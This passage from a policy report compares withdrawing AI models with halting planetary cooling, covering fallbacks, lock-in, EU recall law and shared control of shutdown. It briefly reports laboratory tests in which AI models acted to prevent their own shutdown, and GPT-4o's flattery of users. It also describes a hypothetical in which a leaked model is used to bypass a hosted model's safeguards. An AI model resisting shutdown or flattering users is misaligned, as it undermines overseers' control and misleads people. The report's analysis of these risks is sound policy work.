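
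Cybersecurity is closer to the climate case. If defenders use AI to hold off attackers who are also improving, the threat keeps growing while the defence holds, much as the warming masked by a layer of particles keeps growing. If only the defenders then lost their AI, they would face all of that growth at once.

### Switching to a rival

Customers who lose one AI model can often switch to another, but a planet has no replacement for lost cooling unless someone has built a second system. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the government found the Fable 5 order hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic had also agreed to extra safeguards before the order was lifted, and these may have mattered as much to the reversal.

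Rival models can undermine a withdrawal meant to prevent misuse, as they may have done with Fable 5. They are more helpful when a fault, such as a tendency to flatter, is specific to the withdrawn model, because customers who switch avoid the fault and keep most of the benefit. Switching hardly works for AI companions, because a user grieving for a particular Replika doesn't want a different one.

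Switching to another AI system doesn't help if that system is down too. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a study in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini account for nearly 80% of large language model use. These systems can share weak points. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world.

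Suppose two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together only 0.01% of the time. If a fifth of each supplier's failures come from a shared cause, both are down about 0.2% of the time, roughly twenty times as often. A failure at one supplier might also cause a failure at the other if all its customers switch at once. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Claude's disruptions in early 2026 clustered partly around surges in demand.

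A single government can also restrict two leading suppliers in the same month. During the Fable 5 recall, US officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW, though few people could have depended on a model that was only just coming out. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the administration has not published the framework it now uses for such decisions, and that it isn't clear which models the framework covers. A firm therefore can't easily tell whether the same order would also restrict its backup supplier.

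### Softening the blow

Phasing out planetary cooling gradually helps simply by slowing the change, but phasing out an AI system helps only if customers use the time to test a replacement or retrain staff. Weeks or months may be enough, compared with 50 years to phase out a degree of cooling. In both cases, any harm the system is doing continues during the phase-out.

The two removals of GPT-4o offer a rough test of whether advance notice helps. OpenAI gave no notice in August 2025 and at most a few weeks' notice of the final retirement in early 2026. People protested both times. Notice gives businesses time to adapt their software, but users attached to the model still have nothing to switch to. Keeping the old model available as an option may help these users more. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, describes one user who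 called GPT-5 a disaster but felt better after finding the older models in the settings.

Businesses can also maintain a fallback. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, warns that a second subscription is not enough, because models respond differently to the same instructions. A firm also needs tests that it runs regularly on every model it might switch to. Using the same model through another host avoids most of this work and protects against a failure of the provider's own computers, but it would not have helped with Fable 5, which the order removed from every host. A copy of an open-weight model on the firm's own machines would have kept working in either case, though the firm would have had to pay to run it and would probably have had weaker performance.

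Whether a fallback is worth paying for depends on how often the firm would need it. A firm that lost a third of its output for 12 working days would lose four days' output. A fallback that prevented 80% of the loss would save 3.2 days. If such a withdrawal happened once in ten years, the fallback would save an average of 0.32 days a year, or about 0.13% of annual output. Most firms should therefore pay only for a cheap fallback. A hospital or a power company has reason to spend far more, because a few hours' failure can kill people.

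Regular practice without AI is the remaining option. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students, to work without language models for four days and record each time they wanted one. They postponed some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower standards in their writing. Several had misjudged how long their work would take. But some who turned to other people found them more helpful than the AI, and participants felt they understood their work better and that it was more their own.

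So a few days without AI can show a firm which tasks depend on it. It is less certain that such practice would keep people ready for a real withdrawal, since a study of ten people over four days can't show that. Bonabi and colleagues found that experienced programmers coped better in Italy, which gives some indirect support, but those programmers had learned their trade before ChatGPT existed and kept their skills without drills.

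Practising without AI also reduces output. If staff produce a third less on a day without it, one such day a month lowers the year's output by about 1.6%, roughly twelve times what the fallback in the example would save. Practice makes more sense for the few tasks that can't wait, or where it also preserves a skill staff need to check the AI's work.

A firm that has its staff practise working without AI should choose the days and tasks itself, because people who can choose will tend to leave out the work they can no longer do alone. One student in Oh and colleagues' study said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Developers in METR's study held back tasks for much the same reason.

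## Why an available off switch may go unused, and the rules meant to change that

People usually learn what is wrong with a technology by using it, and the longer they use it, the harder it becomes to give up. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this as a dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

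Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later, when the harms were obvious, change was difficult. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that developed technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one requires changing many others.

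Banning a technology until people understand it doesn't solve the problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that many effects become visible only as people deploy a technology, expand it and build other things around it. The Royal Society says a moratorium on climate engineering would mainly deter responsible researchers and leave reckless ones free to carry on.

### Choosing what is easy to correct

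Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, and advised people to choose what they could easily correct. A decision is easy to correct if mistakes do little damage and people can discover them and end the damage quickly and cheaply. This standard is much more demanding than Removability. Munday's surfaces would fail it at global scale even if every panel could be removed in an afternoon, because a change in rainfall might take decades to detect. A hosted model does well if its fault shows up within days, as GPT-4o's flattery did, but badly if its users slowly lose skill.

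Collingridge also recommended keeping several technologies available and choosing many small units over a few large ones. When nobody can tell what a correction would cost, the option with lower fixed costs is safer because a mistake wastes less money.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive. Croy objects that nobody can tell early on how much flexibility to pay for. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, let alone the cost of the pollution. Mistakes may also prove rare or trivial, and a less flexible technology may be the better choice when a problem is urgent.

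Collingridge answered that people can judge how flexible a system is from the system itself, without predicting its effects. But this doesn't tell them whether the flexibility is worth what they give up for it. In the two-period example, that depended on how likely and how severe the harm was. Croy's own, more modest rule is that developers should always include some correctable options among those they are working on. A government could follow it by funding research on surfaces alongside research on particles, without deciding in advance that removability matters most.

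### Signs of inflexibility

The Royal Society listed six warning signs for judging a technology's flexibility early: a long lead time from idea to use, high capital costs, large production units, a need for major infrastructure, resistance to criticism, and hype about performance and benefits. The more of these signs a technology shows, the more cautious people should be about committing to it. The list came from a 2008 report by the UK's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. Collingridge had used similar signs to study nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

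| Sign | Cooling surfaces | Stratospheric particles | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead time | Days for a roof, probably decades for 1% of the Earth | A few years to start | Months for a new model |
| High capital cost | Up to 2.5 trillion dollars, mostly unrecoverable | Aircraft, then yearly running costs | High for developers, low for customers |
| Large units | No, one roof is enough | Yes, one programme covers the planet | Yes, one model can serve hundreds of millions of people |
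| Major infrastructure | Little | Airfields and hundreds of aircraft | Data centres |
| Resistance to criticism | Little so far | Little so far | Mixed |
| Hype | Some | Little | Common |

The entries for criticism and hype are judgements. OpenAI, for instance, released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, but then published a detailed account of its mistakes. Hype is also hard to recognise at the time, because some extravagant forecasts come true.

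Collingridge developed these signs by studying large, centralised technologies, and they leave out scattered ownership and users' dependence, which are probably the main sources of lock-in for surfaces and for AI respectively. Surfaces look flexible by these signs, mainly because a single roof is such a small unit. But removing them would take the cooperation of millions of owners, whereas a government can close a nuclear power station with one order. Cars are small units too, and they still became very hard to give up.

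### What keeps the switch on

A provider that withdraws a model loses income at once, while much of the harm from leaving it on may fall on other people. Let H be the harm that continued use would do, s the share of that harm that the provider would bear through lawsuits, fines and a damaged reputation, and L the provider's loss from withdrawing. A provider that considers only its own accounts will withdraw the model if

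s × H > L

Suppose continued use would do 100 million dollars of harm, and withdrawal would cost the provider 20 million and its customers 30 million. Withdrawal would leave society 50 million better off, but the provider will choose it only if it expects to bear more than a fifth of the harm.

O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to become less willing to withdraw models as more customers built those models into their own products. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that produced offensive messages, after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many people to depend on it.

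Customers who lose a model may also move to a competitor and stay there, so a careful company may fear losing its market to a careless one. Collingridge thought that competition between companies or states also narrows the options people will consider. If everyone assumes that a technology is the future, they compete to improve it and stop exploring alternatives. A government that sees AI this way may think that withdrawing a leading model would help a rival country.

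Users can resist removal too, as they did in the protests that brought back GPT-4o. In some laboratory tests, AI models have also acted to prevent their own shutdown.

The Royal Society noted that people could switch off machines that capture carbon dioxide with no immediate ill effect, but that attempts to abandon them could still meet strong resistance because of the money already invested. Companies that made reflective film or high-altitude aircraft for planetary cooling would have the same reason to resist ending it.

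Cooling also has a form of lock-in that doesn't depend on anyone's profits. The more warming a programme masks, the more damage a sudden halt would do, so a government might regret having started and still be right to continue. Collingridge described a similar problem in energy planning, the "hedging circle". Planners overestimate demand to be safe and build enough supply to meet it. Consumers then use more energy, which seems to prove the planners right. Similarly, if governments cut emissions more slowly because they could rely on cooling, the extra greenhouse gas would create a need for more cooling.

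Rules can counter these pressures by making the provider bear more of the harm, letting someone else order a withdrawal, or setting the conditions for withdrawal before anyone depends on the system.

### European law

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a "withdrawal" as any measure meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A "recall" is any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once organisations have it. Only a recall removes a system already in use. Both definitions depend on the measure's aim, not its success, so a recall that missed thousands of copies would still count as a recall.

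According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that its "high-risk" system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the organisations using it. High-risk systems include those for listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

That duty doesn't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment published in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

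The exemption therefore protects systems that people may already find hard to give up. It may also discourage repairs, because a provider that substantially redesigns an old system to fix a fault would bring it under the full rules.

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's *Article 93* has allowed it to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises to reduce a serious risk legally binding. A complete recall of an open-weight model would be impossible.

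The July amendment also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises products built on a company's own general-purpose model. The Office can have such a product withdrawn or recalled, and can charge a company that disobeys up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company that earned half its turnover from the product would keep most of that income even after paying the maximum, so the daily charge alone might not make it comply, though the Office can also impose fines.

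Parts of the Act deal with whether people can reverse what a system does. When deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list, the Commission must consider whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Companies can test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before selling them only if people can effectively reverse and disregard the systems' decisions, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*.

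Once the postponed rules apply, Article 14 will require that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override or reverse its outputs and stop it in a safe state. This should prevent some Rebound, such as the harm from a medical device that halts mid-treatment. But these provisions concern single decisions and single machines. They don't require a provider to work out what would happen if hundreds of hospitals lost the same system in one day, or how much skill their doctors would have lost by then.

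The Act also seems to require less repair from a developer that can't recall its product, and it doesn't require developers to keep the ability to recall it. From 2 December 2026, the July amendment bans systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. If users get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system. The amendment gives open-source releases as an example.

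### Voluntary rules and company promises

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework for managing AI risks. O'Brien and colleagues point to its companion playbook, which includes recommendations for organisations that intend to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. Under the framework, organisations should also have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely and without increasing risk. This provision covers Rebound in general terms, but the framework is voluntary, so companies can ignore it.

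The Australian government's *Statement 36*, part of a standard for its own agencies, advises them to have a rollback strategy that protects data and limits its corruption. Corrupted data is a narrow kind of Residue. An agency could restore every record and still have staff who had forgotten how to process a claim without AI.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the safety policies of twelve leading AI companies. Nine of the policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, set conditions for halting deployment. The other three, from Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA, did not.

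These conditions typically apply when a model develops a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, before the company has adequate safeguards. They are mainly promises not to release a model. METR listed nine elements that the policies tend to share, but did not list withdrawing a released model separately. A promise to stop deploying a model could cover withdrawal, but a company under pressure could read it as applying only to new releases.

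All twelve policies allow for revisions, and some companies have changed theirs since METR's comparison. A California law, Senate Bill 53, makes the promises somewhat firmer by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law specifies topics the framework must cover, but each company writes its own, so a company that never promised to withdraw a dangerous model wouldn't break its framework by leaving the model on.

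### Two proposals

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues made an early proposal for dealing with models that prove dangerous after release. It has four stages: preparation, monitoring, carrying out the correction, and recovery. During preparation, a company decides what evidence would trigger a restriction or shutdown and who has the authority to order it. Some triggers could be automatic. The company also agrees on contract terms and fallbacks with its customers, especially where a failure could kill people.

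In one of their hypothetical cases, someone leaks a powerful model, and people use it to bypass the safeguards on another company's hosted model, which then gives out instructions for making airborne rabies. The hosting company considers keeping the model on for trusted customers, but attackers could break into those accounts, so it cuts off access for everyone. It contacts safety-critical customers first and helps them switch to less capable systems or human operators. It restores the model only after testing a repair.

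The plan reduces Lock-in by settling the conditions for withdrawal before much income depends on the model, and it addresses Rebound by preparing fallbacks. It does less about Residue, because recovery mostly means repairing the model and learning from the incident rather than tracing the code or advice the model has already produced. It also does not cover open-weight models, for which O'Brien and colleagues considered such restrictions largely unenforceable.

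*Beyond Remediation* (2026) starts from harm that withdrawing a system cannot repair. It compares the EU AI Act, the NIST framework, a UK government white paper and an OECD incident-reporting framework, and concludes that they leave room for an explicit threshold at which correcting harm afterwards is no longer enough. It calls this threshold the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. A harm is "effectively irreversible" if nobody can restore what it damaged to an equivalent working state within a period that matters for policy.

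To cross the Baseline, a harm must be impossible to reverse, damage trust or reputations in many settings, and spread faster than any authority can correct it. Systems that could cause such harm would need precautions built in beforehand, such as traceable human oversight, labels showing where content came from, and features that slow users down before they act on an output. An irreversible harm confined to a few people would fall under strict liability, meaning the company pays whether or not it was careless. Under the proposal, economic policy would address jobs lost because AI works as intended.

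The proposal would make regulators consider Residue before release, but the threshold is hard to apply. *Beyond Remediation* gives misinformation as an example, and the evidence on how long AI's effects on people's opinions last is mixed. Requiring damage to trust or reputation may also exclude some of the worst harms, such as a pandemic that began with a model's instructions. Before a system was in wide use, regulators would also have to predict how its effects would spread, the kind of prediction Collingridge thought impossible.

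### What the rules leave out

The table shows which of the four questions each rule or proposal addresses.

| Rule or proposal | Legal force | Removability | Residue | Rebound | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Single decisions only | Safe stopping only | Partly, by requiring action |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Since August 2026 | Yes, on request | No | No | Partly, because an outsider can act |
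| EU conditions for real-world tests | Tests only | No | Single decisions only | No | No |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Yes | Little | In general terms | Little |
| Company safety policies | Mostly voluntary | Mainly before release | No | No | Partly, by setting conditions early |
| O'Brien and colleagues' plan | Proposal | Yes, for hosted models | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Systemic Irreversibility Baseline | Proposal | No | Yes | No | No |

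None of the binding rules requires providers to assess, before release, the Residue a system would leave after removal or the Rebound its removal would cause. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage foreseeable risks, and a strict regulator might read that duty as covering lasting effects. But the duty concerns risks from using a system, so it is hard to apply to harm that begins when people can no longer use it.

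This gap matters because a regulator who finds a fault in a widely used system must decide quickly whether to recall it, without knowing how much damage a recall would do. An earlier assessment would at least have identified the customers who couldn't cope without the system. That assessment would need updating, because few customers depend on a system when it is first released.

Climate law doesn't fill this gap for planetary cooling either. The closest rule the Royal Society describes is the precautionary principle, as adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The principle directs attention to lasting effects before anyone acts. But warming also threatens irreversible damage, so both supporters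 and opponents of a cooling programme could appeal to it.

### Who controls the switch

Whoever can easily withdraw an AI system has power over everyone who relies on it. A provider could threaten to cut off a customer or a country, and a government could force the provider to do so, as the United States did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Requiring every system to be removable would extend this power to systems that nobody can now take away, such as a hospital's own copy of an open-weight model.

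One reply is that legal safeguards can limit abuse of this power. Before the EU's AI Office finds that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can see much of the evidence and defend itself, and the Office must publish its decision. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel a fine. Providers of general-purpose models also have procedural rights when they face withdrawal or recall, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*.

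But these safeguards mainly protect companies, and a customer who would lose the system has much less say. They also take time. If national authorities ask the AI Office to act on a product it supervises, it has up to four months just to tell them whether it will, while a provider can switch off a hosted model within hours.

Several bodies could also share control. Collingridge later wrote that learning by trial and error requires different interest groups "sharing power, each having a veto". Vetoes are useful when deciding whether to start something, because people who would bear the risks could insist on a smaller or more flexible version. But a veto over stopping would let any one group keep a harmful system running.

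Suppose three bodies judge a system independently. Each has a 70% chance of favouring withdrawal if the system is harmful, and a 10% chance if it is safe. The chance of withdrawal then depends heavily on the voting rule.

| Who can order a withdrawal | Chance of withdrawing a harmful system | Chance of withdrawing a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 97% | 27% |
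| Any two of the three | 78% | 3% |
| All three together | 34% | 0.1% |

Requiring any two of the three bodies to agree leads to fewer mistaken withdrawals than relying on a single body, and makes it more likely that a harmful system is withdrawn. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates mistaken withdrawals, but the chance of withdrawing a harmful system falls well below the 53% that made a removable technology worth choosing in the earlier example. Real bodies would not be fully independent. If all three relied on the provider's data, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and sharing control would help less.

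Narrower powers offer further protection. A regulator might be allowed to order a return to an earlier version or limit certain uses, but need a court's approval for a full shutdown. Rival systems and open-weight copies weaken the switch further by giving customers alternatives, but they also make dangerous abilities harder to withdraw. Control over cooling surfaces is so scattered that no single government could remove them all, so none could use their removal as a threat.

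Leaving a system on is also an exercise of power. A company that keeps a harmful model running imposes the harm on people who never agreed to it, as would a government that kept releasing particles while another country's rains failed. Collingridge wanted the people affected to take part in such decisions, but Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to determine who they are. They would include everyone in the case of planetary cooling, and for a hosted model they could include people who have never used it, such as patients whose doctors rely on it.
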